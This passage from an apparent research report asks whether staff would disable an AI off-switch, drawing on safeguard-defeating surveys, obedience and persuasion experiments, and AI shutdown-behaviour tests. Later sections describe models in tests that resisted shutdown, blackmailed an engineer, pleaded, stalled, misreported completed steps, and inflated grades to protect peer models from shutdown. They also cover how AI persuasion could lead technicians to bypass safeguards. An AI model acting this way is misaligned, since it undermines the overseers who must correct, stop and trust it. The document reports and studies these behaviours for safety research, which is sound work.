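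Newer field studies provide more evidence on motives than on frequency. Casey, Hanley and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring the culture for safety in manufacturing*, surveyed and interviewed staff at 70 wood and metal manufacturers in New South Wales, Australia. They found a constant tension between safety and output, and some signs that younger workers learned to take shortcuts by watching experienced ones. One operator called safety a very big concern but ranked efficiency and productivity as the main ones, and added that managers would not force anyone to work on an unsafe site. In Quebec, Haghighi, Jocelyn and Chinniah had five safety practitioners assess 18 machines in four plants. The practitioners chose machines on which people had already bypassed safeguards, so this study cannot show how often workers do so either.

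The German respondents also selected themselves. DGUV recruited them at safety fairs and seminars, in trade journals and through social media. People who answer a questionnaire about defeating safeguards may have seen more of it than their colleagues, which would raise the estimates. But they may also work for firms that take safety seriously, or see only what workers let them see, and so report too little. Nobody knows which effect is larger. Together, the studies make it very unlikely that defeating is rare in metalworking, but they do not support a figure as precise as 27.2%.

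### From machine guards to AI hardware

None of these studies looked at a data centre, so their figures should not be used to estimate how often staff would disable an AI off-switch. The motives they found apply more readily. A shutdown that interrupts a costly training run puts staff under the same kind of pressure as a guard that halts production. A team that has overridden several false trips without harm could also come to see overrides as routine, particularly if its managers know and do not object.

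A machine guard can get in the operator's way many times in a shift, but staff would probably not notice a cut-off device in the power supply on most days. Since the German respondents thought that workers least often defeated the least obstructive devices, staff might leave such a cut-off alone for long periods. They would be tempted to disable a safeguard when it misfired, when a test required an interruption, or when a faulty licence check stopped a working chip. These are troubleshooting and repair jobs, during which factory workers most often defeat safeguards. The temptation may also be stronger when an interruption loses more work, as it did with the machine tools whose programs started again from the beginning. Staff who can resume a stopped training run from a recent saved copy have less reason to prevent the stop.

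Factory workers who open a guard risk their own hands, and about half of the German respondents knew of an accident or a near miss. A technician who disables an AI off-switch faces no such immediate danger and may never see a near miss, and so has one less reason to be careful. On the other hand, a machine operator can often act alone and gains directly from working faster, whereas disabling a building's power cut-off may take several people who have no bonus at stake.

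The surveys also leave out missed tests, hasty resets and stop buttons that nobody presses, because they cover only safeguards that somebody deliberately disabled. For a mechanism that sits idle most of the time, the kind of neglect that left the Buncefield switch useless may be more common than deliberate disabling, but these studies provide no figures for it.

DGUV also did not ask whether anyone had talked a worker into defeating a safeguard. The fitters who explained to customers how to do it are the nearest equivalent to an AI system that gives technical advice, because staff had reason to regard them as experts on the machine. The number of customers who followed the advice is unknown. In the Swiss figures, tolerance and orders from above account for only 6% of the reasons. Companies may have been reluctant to blame their managers, but the low figure fits other evidence that workers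 often defeat safeguards without anyone urging them to.

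## Experiments on how people respond to requests from others and from machines

Experimenters can make a request and count how many people comply, whereas surveys cannot show how many more workers would disable a safeguard if someone asked them to. These experiments have mostly taken place in hospitals, laboratories and online surveys. None of the participants was maintaining a shutdown mechanism, so applying the results to one involves some guesswork.

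### A telephone order on a hospital ward

One of the best-known experiments of this kind put trained staff in a position close to a maintainer's by telling them to do something that broke a written safety rule. In the study, which Charles Hofling and his colleagues reported in 1966, a researcher telephoned 22 nurses on night duty at a psychiatric hospital. The caller claimed to be a doctor from the psychiatry department, whom none of the nurses had met, and told each of them to give a patient 20 mg of a drug with a labeled maximum daily dose of 10 mg. The drug was not on the ward's stock list, and hospital rules did not let nurses give medication on a telephoned order.

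*Hofling Hospital Experiment (1966)*, an evidence review by the educational website Simply Psychology, reports that 21 of the 22 nurses set out to give the drug. It was a harmless placebo, and a hidden observer stopped each trial before any patient received it.

In interviews soon afterwards, about half of the 21 nurses said they had not noticed the overdose. The others had noticed it but assumed that a doctor's dose must be safe. A clearer label might have helped the first group but not the second, who had read the label and trusted the caller more. The nurses also said that doctors often gave orders by telephone and became seriously annoyed if anyone refused. The rule against such orders therefore no longer worked as a warning, much like the approval procedure for bypasses at Rotterdam.

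Hofling's team described the same situation to 33 nurses and student nurses at another hospital, and 31 of them said they would refuse. Most were students, and none had an impatient doctor on the phone, so these differences may explain part of the gap. But Mazzocco and colleagues found a similar gap in a 2025 survey of 414 adults about Stanley Milgram's experiments of the 1960s, in which volunteers gave what they believed were electric shocks to another person. The adults predicted far less obedience than Milgram's volunteers had shown, and less for themselves than for other people. A company would probably learn little by asking its technicians whether they would refuse an improper request to bypass a trip.

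### Why most nurses refused in 1977

Eleven years later, Rank and Jacobson telephoned 18 hospital nurses with an order for an overdose, and only two prepared to give it. They had changed three things:

| | Hofling, 1966 | Rank and Jacobson, 1977 |
|---|---|---|
| Caller | A doctor the nurses had never met | A real doctor whose name they knew |
| Drug | Invented for the experiment | Valium, which they knew well |
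| Colleagues | Possibly nobody available to ask | Nurses free to consult one another |
| Nurses who began to comply | 21 of 22 (95%) | 2 of 18 (11%) |

The samples are tiny, but a gap this wide is unlikely to be due to chance. With 95% confidence, the underlying rate was at least 77% in Hofling's experiment and at most 35% in the later one.

All three things changed at once, so the experiment cannot show which of them mattered. The doctor's name is the least likely explanation, since a familiar name should, if anything, have made the order more credible. Knowing the drug probably helped, because a nurse who knows what too much Valium does is less likely to overlook the dose or assume the doctor has a good reason for it. A colleague could offer a second opinion and make refusing less awkward. Nursing may also have changed in the meantime.

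A maintainer who understands what a trip protects against, and can ask someone else who understands it, is in roughly the same position as the nurses in the 1977 study. Consultation helps much less when nobody in the conversation understands the hazard, as happened at Sterigenics.

More recent simulations fall between the two results. In 2020 Delaloye and colleagues had a senior doctor deliberately give 48 teams an incorrect drug order during a simulated resuscitation of a child. Exactly half of the teams followed it. Teams were more likely to follow the order when their members were poor at challenging one another and when the doctor behaved more hierarchically, although the researchers did not deliberately vary either factor.

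In *A behavioural study of obedience in health professional students*, Violato and colleagues tested whether 59 trainee paramedics and respiratory therapists would object when an actor playing a senior anaesthetist kept failing to insert a breathing tube into a mannequin. Simply Psychology reports that 38 challenged the anaesthetist directly and 21 did not. A short writing exercise meant to make students readier to speak up had no significant effect. Staying silent differs from carrying out a dangerous order, so the two simulations measure different things. In both, people who were trained or in training let a senior colleague's error pass when they had good grounds to question it.

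Milgram's experiments show how much the setting can affect obedience. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) combined data from 21 versions of his experiment. Of the 740 participants, 43.6% continued to the maximum voltage. The rate depended on eight factors, including how legitimate and directive the experimenter was, whether other people pressed the participant to disobey, and how far the participant was from the experimenter and the victim.

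Distance could make a technician either less or more likely to obey an AI system that sends written messages. Milgram found less obedience when the experimenter was out of the room, and an AI has no physical presence. But he also found more obedience when the victim was out of sight, and the people endangered by a weakened off-switch would be distant and unidentified. An AI would normally have no rank in the organisation, unless it wrote in somebody else's name. Hofling's caller had no real authority, but claiming to be a doctor was enough to get nurses to follow his instructions.

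### Phishing in a hospital system

Phishing messages are fraudulent emails that try to get people to follow a link, open a file or reveal a password. Many employers send their staff harmless imitations and show a short lesson to anyone who clicks. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues report a trial of this method among 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a Californian hospital system, in 2023. The hospital randomly assigned the staff to five groups. They received one imitation message in each of eight months. Four groups saw different kinds of lesson after a click, and the fifth saw only an error page.

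Training reduced the share of staff who clicked by an average of 1.7 percentage points. The choice of message mattered far more. The least effective of the ten messages fooled 1.8% of recipients, and the most effective fooled 30.8%.

Over the eight months, 56% of the employees clicked at least once. On average, they clicked on about one in eight messages. If everyone had been equally likely to fall for a given message, about 65% would have clicked at least once. The real figure is not much lower, so the clicks did not come only from a small group of careless people. Hundreds of employees avoided the first seven messages and then clicked on the eighth.

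The training would do little to stop an attacker who needs only one person's password. If ten people each receive one message and each has a 13% chance of clicking, there is a 75% chance that at least one of them will click. Reducing each person's chance by 1.7 percentage points, as the training did, lowers that to 70%.

One reason for the weak effect is that few people read the lessons. More than half of the training sessions lasted less than ten seconds, and staff completed only 24% of them. Employees who had completed an interactive lesson were about 19% less likely to click later. They may have been more careful to begin with, but those who completed a plain page of advice showed no such benefit, which is some evidence against that explanation. The hospital also required a yearly security course, and how recently people had taken it made no detectable difference. In an earlier trial with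 14,000 employees of another organisation, Lain and colleagues found no benefit from this kind of training and some evidence of harm.

The result applies fairly directly to maintainers' passwords, which technicians guard much as office staff do. It applies less well to the shutdown itself, because clicking a link takes a second and feels routine, while bypassing a trip may need a permit and a colleague's agreement. The help-desk calls in the Clorox case fall somewhere between the two.

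The trial did not compare AI-written messages with human-written ones, so it cannot show whether a language model would have fooled more of the staff. But the ten messages differed so much in effect that a tool which reliably produced messages as effective as the best of them would help an attacker far more than this training protected the staff.

### A robot that asks to stay on

Machines can also make requests on their own behalf. Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018, *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants...*) tested whether people would leave a robot on because it asked them to. The 85 participants, nearly all students and on average 23 years old, each spent about ten minutes planning a week's activities with Nao, a small humanoid robot, and answering its questions. The robot joked and talked about itself with some participants and kept strictly to the task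 with the others. An experimenter in another room secretly chose its responses.

The experimenter then told the participants over a loudspeaker that they could switch the robot off if they liked. The robot begged about half of them not to and said it was afraid. Of the 43 people who heard this plea, 13 left the robot on, compared with one of the 42 who didn't hear it. The difference is 28 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 15 points.

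Some participants said they felt sorry for the robot or did not want to act against its will. Others were curious about what it would do next, or afraid of doing something wrong. The robot's friendliness had no significant effect on whether people left it on, although those who liked it more reported more stress afterwards.

Participants who switched the robot off waited an average of 10 seconds before trying to do so if it had objected, and just under 5 if it had not. The delay was longest, averaging 14 seconds, when a robot that had been purely businesslike pleaded. Horstmann and colleagues suggest that the plea clashed with the impression people had formed of the robot. Times in that group varied greatly, so a few very slow participants may have raised the average considerably.

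Participants lost nothing by leaving the robot on, and nobody had given them a reason to switch it off. Even so, 70% of those who heard its plea switched it off. People may show a robot even less sympathy when somebody in charge insists. Horstmann and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which Christoph Bartneck and others repeated one of Milgram's studies with a robot in the victim's place. An experimenter urged anyone who wanted to stop to continue, and every participant gave the robot the maximum shock, though many were visibly uncomfortable.

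The two experiments suggest that a machine's plea has the most influence when the decision is optional, though they used different robots and tasks. If that holds for AI hardware, staff should be harder to talk out of stopping a system under a rule that specifies when they must stop it than under one that leaves the decision to them. OpenAI's 30-minute rule is closer to the first kind.

A rack of servers is also much less lifelike than a small humanoid robot with a voice. But a trained technician shutting down the servers might have worked with the AI for months, while the students had known the robot for ten minutes. The experiment cannot show which difference matters more.

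### Following a robot through smoke

People may also do what a machine tells them because they think it knows better. *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016) describes an experiment in which 26 people each interacted with a guide robot in an ordinary task. The researchers then set off fire alarms and released artificial smoke, and each participant had to choose whether to follow the robot. All 26 followed it, although it had guided half of them badly minutes before.

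The emergency seems to have been necessary for people to trust the robot. In the same team's experiments without an emergency, people did not trust a robot that had already made mistakes, according to Computerworld (2016). Robinette compared people's trust in the robot during the emergency to the way they trust satellite navigation, "maybe a little bit too much".

When there is smoke and an alarm is sounding, a person in an unfamiliar place may follow the only guidance available without trusting it much. The experiment cannot distinguish this from real trust. In either case, people followed the guidance despite its earlier errors, at a time when bad advice could do the most harm.

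This result bears on the decision to stop a machine or reset it after a trip, which staff may have to make quickly and with poor information. During the flood of alarms at Rotterdam, the operators might have been very glad of an AI assistant that offered a plausible explanation. Unlike the participants in the smoke, though, they knew their plant well and had written procedures. Robinette's robot was simply faulty, and its influence did not depend on persuasion, so the result applies to honest but mistaken advice at least as well as to manipulation.

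### AI against human persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that language models can persuade people. It reports four experiments, run between October 2025 and May 2026, with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. The models included ones from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. The newest were Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20, and later models may be more persuasive.

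In the first three experiments, British volunteers recruited online rated their agreement with a policy proposal from 0 to 100. They then discussed the proposal by text, typically for 14 minutes, with either a person or an AI trying to persuade them. Nobody told them which they were talking to. Afterward, they rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic, and the researchers measured each persuader's effect against that group.

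| Human persuaders | Number | Effect on agreement (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random online volunteers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional fundraising canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, had chosen the topics, spent about eight paid hours on research and could win up to £1,000. Afterwards, 43 of them trained for another eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. Their results did not improve significantly, and the AI stayed 4.1 points ahead.

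The AI normally answered in under a second with almost 300 words, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. It lost its lead only when the researchers restricted it to roughly the debaters' length and speed, and it then did exactly as well as the coached debaters. It also made far fewer factual claims under the restriction, about 12 per conversation instead of 37. Across all the groups, human and AI, the number of claims correlated closely with the effect on opinion. Because the restriction changed both length and speed, it is unclear which of the two gave the AI its lead.

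The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, so claims did not have to be true to persuade. Participants who suspected their partner of making things up were hardly more likely to have heard false claims than other participants. This is a concern for maintainers because several of the accidents described earlier began with a plausible false belief.

A maintainer can often check claims about the hardware, such as whether a chamber still contains gas or a valve closes when tested. The volunteers lacked this defence because whether a government should adopt a policy is partly a question of values, which measurement can't settle. Knowledge may also help. The AI's lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among volunteers who knew more about the issue, compared with 7.0 among those who knew less. The difference is modest, but a maintainer should know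 a familiar shutdown system much better than a volunteer knows a policy.

Most of the effect also faded. At a follow-up five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. An AI trying to get a technician to skip a test six months later would therefore have to keep up the conversation, and nobody knows whether repeated conversations would add to the effect. Fading offers less protection when the decision is immediate, as it was when the Sterigenics supervisor, believing the gas washes were unnecessary, handed over a password.

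### From opinions to actions

Changing someone's opinion does not guarantee that they will act on it. In their fourth experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues gave 2,888 people a £1 bonus each and the chance to donate any part of it to Save the Children. Some first talked with Claude Opus 4.6, and others with one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Compared with a neutral conversation, the AI increased the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers increased it by 7 pence. About four and a half months later, neither the AI conversations nor those with canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

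In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked 14,779 British adults to talk with an AI about a real petition on a subject such as nuclear disarmament or animal welfare. To sign, participants had to go to a separate website and enter their name and email address. The conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

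The versions of the AI that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Across the 15 combinations of model and method in the first experiment, the correlation between the two effects was close to zero (0.05). Supplying facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions, but it increased signatures the least of the eight approaches in the second experiment. All eight increased signatures, by between 16 and 24 points.

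Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported it. Hackenburg and colleagues describe this as the difference between persuading people and mobilising them.

That distinction matters more for a shutdown than the headline figures. Workers in many factories already regard some safeguards as a nuisance. If the petition result carries over, an AI might more easily prompt a person who already wants to bypass a trip than convince someone who thinks the trip is essential. A technician's stated opinion of a safeguard, before or after talking to an AI, would then also be a poor guide to how they will treat it.

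It is uncertain whether the result carries over to technicians asked to bypass a safeguard. Signing a petition is legal, takes a minute and carries little risk, whereas a technician who bypasses a safeguard without permission can lose their job. The experiments also paid people to take part in the conversation, but a busy technician can stop reading.

### What makes a model persuasive

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested whether larger language models are more persuasive, using 19 models, 707 political issues and 76,977 British participants. They estimated that a model trained with ten times as much computing power would shift opinions by 1.6 points more. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, thought to be the same size, differed in persuasiveness by about twice that much, apparently because OpenAI had trained them differently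 after the initial stage.

Training a model specifically to persuade also made it considerably more persuasive. In one method, a second model predicted which of at least 12 possible replies would change the participant's mind most, and the system sent that one. This raised the effect of a small open model that can run on a laptop from about 6 points to 9, matching a much larger commercial model. Models told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible.

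Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point on average. That is somewhat reassuring, since an AI used inside a company could collect a lot of information about the staff. But the models in the study had only details such as a participant's age, politics and initial opinion. The study did not test the kind of information an assistant would have after working with a technician for a year, including how that person makes decisions and which pressures they are under.

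The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. A developer that rewarded a model for persuading people could therefore unintentionally produce one that misleads them. For a company worried about its off-switch, how a developer trained a model may be a better warning sign than the model's size.

Conversations with an AI persuaded people 41% to 52% more effectively than a 200-word message written by one. So an AI that could only leave notes in a maintenance log would presumably have less influence on a technician than one that could answer the technician's objections.

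### Persuading a maintainer

None of these experiments tested whether an AI could persuade a technician to weaken a shutdown. Dassanayake and colleagues pointed out a gap of this kind in 2025. The 2026 studies do not fill it, because they measured political opinions, petition signatures and small donations, and the researchers told the models what to argue for.

The nurses in the hospital experiments most resemble maintainers because they were professionals with written rules and a physical task, but the request came from a person. The persuasion studies used real AI systems, but their participants had no professional duty to refuse. Combining the 95% compliance rate from one hospital experiment with the AI's lead in the persuasion studies would not show that technicians are easy targets, especially since most of the nurses in Rank and Jacobson's experiment refused.

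A maintainer could be harder for an AI to persuade than the volunteers in the online studies. Those volunteers talked to one stranger about a subject in which they had little at stake, and no colleague could interrupt. Hackenburg and colleagues caution that the AI's lead over strangers may not extend to people whom the listener knows and trusts, and a technician has many such people nearby. A technician would also usually know that the messages came from an AI, but this may help less than one would expect, since earlier research has not found that labelling a message as AI-generated makes it less persuasive.

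A direct test would need trained maintainers working on simulated equipment under realistic rules. One group would receive a request from an AI to bypass a safeguard, and another would receive the same request from a person. A third group would receive no request, because the factory surveys suggest that some people would bypass the safeguard anyway.

Such a test would be hard to run on a useful scale. Suppose 20% of maintainers bypassed the safeguard unprompted and 25% did so after talking to an AI. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, researchers would need about 1,100 people in each group. They could easily find that many online volunteers, but not that many trained maintainers. With 22 people in each group, the number of nurses Hofling telephoned, an experiment would be likely to detect the AI's influence only if the AI raised the bypass rate by almost 40 percentage points.

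## How AI models have behaved when facing shutdown

In the persuasion experiments, researchers told each model what to argue for, but in tests of shutdown behaviour they usually tell a model that people plan to turn it off, replace it or restrict it, and then let it respond as it chooses. Some models have interfered directly with the software meant to stop them. A hardware off-switch is supposed to make such interference useless, so how models have treated the people involved matters more here. In tests, models have pleaded, argued, stalled, misreported and threatened.

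### Pleas and blackmail at a fictional company

The best-known test appears in Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, which reported how the model behaved in safety testing. The testers asked the model to act as an assistant at a fictional company and gave it access to emails. The emails implied that the company would soon take the model offline and replace it with another AI, and that the engineer responsible for the replacement was having an extramarital affair. The testers also told the model to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals.

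Claude Opus 4 often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead. It did so in 84% of runs even when the emails described the new system as more capable and sharing Claude's values, and more often when they implied that its values were different.

To get this result, Anthropic had to design a scenario in which the model could only blackmail the engineer or accept its replacement. When it had more options, the model showed a strong tendency to argue for its survival by ethical means, such as emailing pleas to key decision-makers. The 84% rate is therefore weak evidence of how often a model with an ordinary range of options would threaten anybody. The pleas may matter more to people who maintain a shutdown, because a model can plead without breaking the law or knowing anyone's secrets. In the robot experiment, pleading was enough to make some people leave the machine on.

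In 2025 Aengus Lynch and colleagues tried a similar set-up on models from several developers. This time an executive planned the shutdown, and five leading models blackmailed him in 79% to 96% of runs. The behaviour was therefore not specific to one company's training. However, all the models faced the same contrived choice, so testing several of them didn't make it more realistic. According to Rogelberg's *The AI kill switch just got harder to find* (2026), the research covered 16 models, and Anthropic reported no such behaviour in actual use of Claude.

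Another objection is that the models were playing a part, since an affair, a deadline and an imminent shutdown make a familiar plot, and language models are trained on many stories. Anthropic found some evidence that this can happen. An early version of Claude Opus 4 sometimes took on the character of a deceptive AI from the company's earlier research, probably because its training data included published transcripts of that research. Whether the model was acting would make little difference to the engineer it threatened, but it matters for prediction, because a dramatic story might set off behaviour that a routine maintenance request would not.

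Claude Opus 4 also nearly always described its actions openly and made no attempt to hide them. Anthropic's staff spent dozens of hours reviewing transcripts and saw only blatant attempts at self-preservation. They reasoned that if the model had made many subtle attempts, they would have caught at least a few of the clumsier ones. When they told it to do something harmful discreetly, it consistently failed to conceal what it was doing.

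Apollo Research, which Anthropic hired to test an early version, was more alarmed. It saw the model forge legal documents and advised against releasing that version because the model deceived people so often when deception was useful. Anthropic largely attributed this to the early version's willingness to follow harmful instructions. In most of its tests, Apollo told the model to pursue a goal "at any cost". Anthropic believed it had since largely fixed the problem, but had no results from the same tests on the finished model.

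### When the model has a harmless option

Threats became very rare when models had another option. *The Shadow Self* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 AI agents in workplace scenarios that contained no harmful request and always offered at least one harmless solution. Blackmail occurred in 0.3% of the runs designed to allow it.

In scenarios that involved a threat of shutdown or new restrictions, the agents did something harmful in 15.8% of runs. This figure counts whichever harm a scenario was built to allow, such as lying or leaking private data, so it does not measure how often the agents resisted shutdown. The average across all the scenarios was 20.9%, and the rate reached 26.0% where the temptation was to save effort. Chen and colleagues suggest that the rate was lower under threat because developers have trained models hard on shutdown in particular.

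Agents deceived people in 37.0% of the runs designed to allow deception, often treating the lie as a practical way to get the task done. This is the more troubling result for anyone who relies on a model's reports. Another language model judged the runs, but human reviewers checked 60 of them and agreed with it 95% of the time about whether the agent had taken the harmful action.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SurvAIval*, looked more closely at shutdown itself. In their 142 scenarios, a simulated person hands an agent a decision about its own future, such as whether to accept deletion, pass its work to a replacement or give up computing power. They tested 15 models from six developers and counted four kinds of self-preservation:

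- open objection, such as arguing, pleading or proposing an alternative that keeps the agent running;
- delay, such as stalling or passing the decision back to the person;
- covert distortion, such as misreporting results or claiming to have taken a step;
- intervention in the mechanism that would remove the agent.

Under the study's definition, which does not imply intent, the agents showed self-preservation in 26.4% of episodes. Rates ranged from 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 64% for its older Gemini 3.1 Pro.

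An agent can object and still comply, so Zhang and colleagues also checked whether the person got the outcome they needed. In 70% of the self-preservation cases (about 18% of all episodes), they did not. In 43% of the self-preservation cases (about 11% of all episodes), the agent appeared to comply in the conversation, but the log of its actions showed that it had never taken the step it promised or claimed to have taken. The Buncefield operators had a similar problem, because they relied on a switch that had passed its tests but could not work.

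Self-preservation blocked the outcome in 24% of episodes when the agent was threatened with permanent deletion, and in 12% when the scenario only restricted it. Agents were most reluctant to give up access or computing power, showing self-preservation in 69% of the episodes where they stood to lose either. Hardware controls take away the same things, for example when a chip licence expires or a server is disconnected.

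The overall rate needs some discounting because many of the scenarios deliberately combined several pressures, such as permanent deletion and the absence of any review. The person also left the decision to the agent, which a company with a clear shutdown rule would not do. Passing the decision back to a human also counts as delay, although many companies would want an AI to do that if asked to decide its own future.

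Perez cites a July 2026 report in which the UK government's AI Security Institute said that every frontier model it tested had tried to cheat in its evaluations, and that none reliably admitted it. Those models were not facing shutdown, but if a model will not admit to cheating on a test, staff have little reason to accept its word that a safeguard is back in service.

### Advice from an interested party

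Open argument against a shutdown is harder to judge than a false report. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes a test in which a user is considering shutting down or replacing an AI system. A model fails if it argues against the shutdown by citing the risks of the transition, money already spent or the loss of institutional memory. This is a definition for an experiment, not a finding about released models. It is debatable, because an honest consultant might raise all of these points and would sometimes be right to.

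A manager who reads one argument from an AI cannot tell whether the AI's own future has influenced it. Comparing it with the AI's argument in a similar case where its future is not at stake would help. Zhang and colleagues describe work by Migliarini and colleagues, who asked models to judge the same upgrade twice, once when the model was due for replacement and once when it was not. The verdicts were sometimes inconsistent, and models favoured themselves most when the successor was only slightly better. A mild bias would produce this pattern, because it can change a close decision but not a clear one. Maintenance decisions are often close. Whether to test a valve this week or next month may depend on small differences in cost and risk, and biased advice would be hard to notice.

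### Models that protect other models

Companies increasingly use AI models to monitor and grade each other, so a maintainer may also learn about one AI system from another. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, a study of eight leading models by researchers at two Californian universities, found that these monitors may report inaccurately.

*AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) describes a scenario at a fictional company in which one model had to evaluate another, and an accurate evaluation would lead to the second model's shutdown. Nobody told the first model to prevent this. Some models inflated the grades to keep the other model above the shutdown threshold. In some cases, they falsified the scores only when they thought nobody was watching.

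Claude Haiku 4.5 instead refused openly, called the task unethical and argued that the other model deserved an appeal. In some cases it tried to talk the user out of shutting that model down. Of all the behaviour in these tests, this comes closest to an AI trying to influence the person who controls a shutdown.

*Peer Preservation in LLMs* repeated the main tests on five of the models and confirmed that they favoured their peers, more so when they had worked well together. The size of the effect was less stable. Results for Gemini 3 Flash differed from the published ones by more than 20 percentage points. When the original researchers reran that model with their own unchanged set-up, their results also differed from those they had published. The developer may have updated the model, in which case test results for a commercial model can go out of date without notice.

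The replication also replaced the second model with a human employee who would lose their job after a bad grade. Across the four models tested this way, the protection was about as strong for people as for machines. This is evidence against the idea that AI systems are loyal to their own kind. The results would be better explained by a general reluctance to harm anyone the model has worked with, or by imitation of people, who often behave the same way. In Axios' *When AI agents help each other instead of following orders* (2026), Yujin Potter, one of the original researchers, says that "peer-preservation" describes an outcome and does not imply a motive. Other researchers told journalists that the study treated the models too much like people, or that the models may have recognised that they were in a simulation.

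Whichever of these explanations is correct, an inflated report is no more useful to the staff who receive it. If a monitor avoids giving reports that would lead to a system's shutdown, the staff who can shut it down may never learn that they need to act.

### Unclear instructions

Some of the most dramatic results seem to depend on how the testers worded their instructions. Kahn reports that in March 2026, Google DeepMind researchers examined earlier findings of blackmail and other scheming and traced them largely to prompts that stressed how important it was for the model to achieve its goal. The risk dropped to almost nothing without such language, which businesses almost never use in their prompts. *SchemeArena* (2026) similarly reports that four models each schemed in 74% to 81% of runs when testers gave them an explicit long-term goal.

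The instruction to Claude Opus 4 to consider its goals was of this kind. But Dawn Song, who led the study of models protecting each other, told Kahn that her team's prompts did not stress the importance of the task. Emphasis on goals therefore explains the blackmail better than it explains the inflated grades.

How often models avoid being shut down also depends on their instructions about shutdown. Thorstad discusses an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next one would trigger a shutdown. The three most capable models avoided being stopped in 88% to 95% of runs. When instructed to comply with shutdown, GPT-5 avoided it in 0% of runs and OpenAI's o3 in 2%, but Grok 4 still did so in 72%. Grok 4's rate dropped to 2% once the instructions gave shutdown priority over everything else.

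Google DeepMind's researchers then explained to three leading models how to shut themselves down, and the resistance disappeared. It also disappeared when they explained that the models were being shut down so a more capable system could replace them. A model trying to survive should have resisted more after hearing that, so these models had probably misunderstood the order or given the task too much weight. However, according to Zhang and colleagues, Schlatter's team found that models that already resisted shutdown did so modestly more when told they would never run again.

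A general instruction to behave well has less effect. When Chen and colleagues added an instruction to avoid legally or ethically questionable behaviour, the rate of harmful actions fell only from 20% to 17%. About 8% of all runs changed from harmful to safe, but another 5% changed from safe to harmful.

### Orders the model has reason to doubt

A model sometimes has a fair reason to ignore an order to stop. A shutdown request normally reaches it as text, and outsiders can plant text in the files and web pages it reads. Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, therefore gave seven models a way to check whether a request came from their operator. They inserted requests to stop 63,000 times into records of software work already under way.

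When the check was available, the models failed to comply in 0.8% of cases on one set of tasks, 3.6% on another and 1.4% in recorded sessions with real developers. In the developer sessions, four of the seven models always complied. The table gives the results for the set of tasks with the most resistance and for two further tests in which the models could not check. In the second test, the researchers hid an unauthorised stop request in data that the model read, so the right response was to carry on.

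| Model | Ignored a real request (check available) | Ignored a real request (no check) | Obeyed a planted request (no check) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

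Fable 5 ignored almost a quarter of genuine requests to stop when it could not check them, but it ignored none when it could check them. Much of what looks like resistance in simpler tests may therefore be caution about who is giving the order. The models that stopped most readily for their operator also tended to be the easiest for an impostor to stop.

Doubt does not explain every case. In the developer sessions, about 61% of the failures came after the check had confirmed that the request was genuine. These failures made up under 1% of all requests. The models often said that the task came first or that they had nearly finished. In one run, Kimi K3 confirmed an order to shut down and then asked to postpone it because it had completed a repair but not submitted it. Operators at a refinery have given much the same reason for keeping a unit running.

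In most of the failures on the two sets of benchmark tasks, the model kept working instead of formally refusing or asking to postpone. The models often still gave a reason, and on the set with the most resistance, the most common reason was that the request looked suspicious. In the developer sessions, about 70% of the failures were explicit refusals or requests to postpone, which left the decision to a person. A technician can cut the power without the model's consent, but may well decide to wait after reading that the model is "almost finished".

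### Models that suspect a test

Models often notice that they are being tested, and this can distort the evidence in either direction. A model that suspects a test may behave better than it otherwise would, which makes it look safer than it is. It may also treat the situation as fiction and act like the villain the story seems to call for, so the results exaggerate the danger.

The blackmail experiments point to the first effect. Zhang and colleagues report figures from Lynch's team showing that Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of runs when it wrote that it believed the events were real, and in 6.5% when it wrote that it was in a test. Suppose a later model had the same two rates and suspected a test in nine out of ten test runs. It would blackmail someone in about 11% of test runs, and its developer might conclude that the problem was modest. In real use, where it did not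 suspect a test, the rate would be five times as high.

That calculation assumes that the suspicion causes the good behaviour. The figures cannot prove this, because nobody assigned the model its belief. A model already inclined to blackmail might be more likely to describe the situation as real, or some detail in its reasoning might have influenced both its belief and its behaviour.

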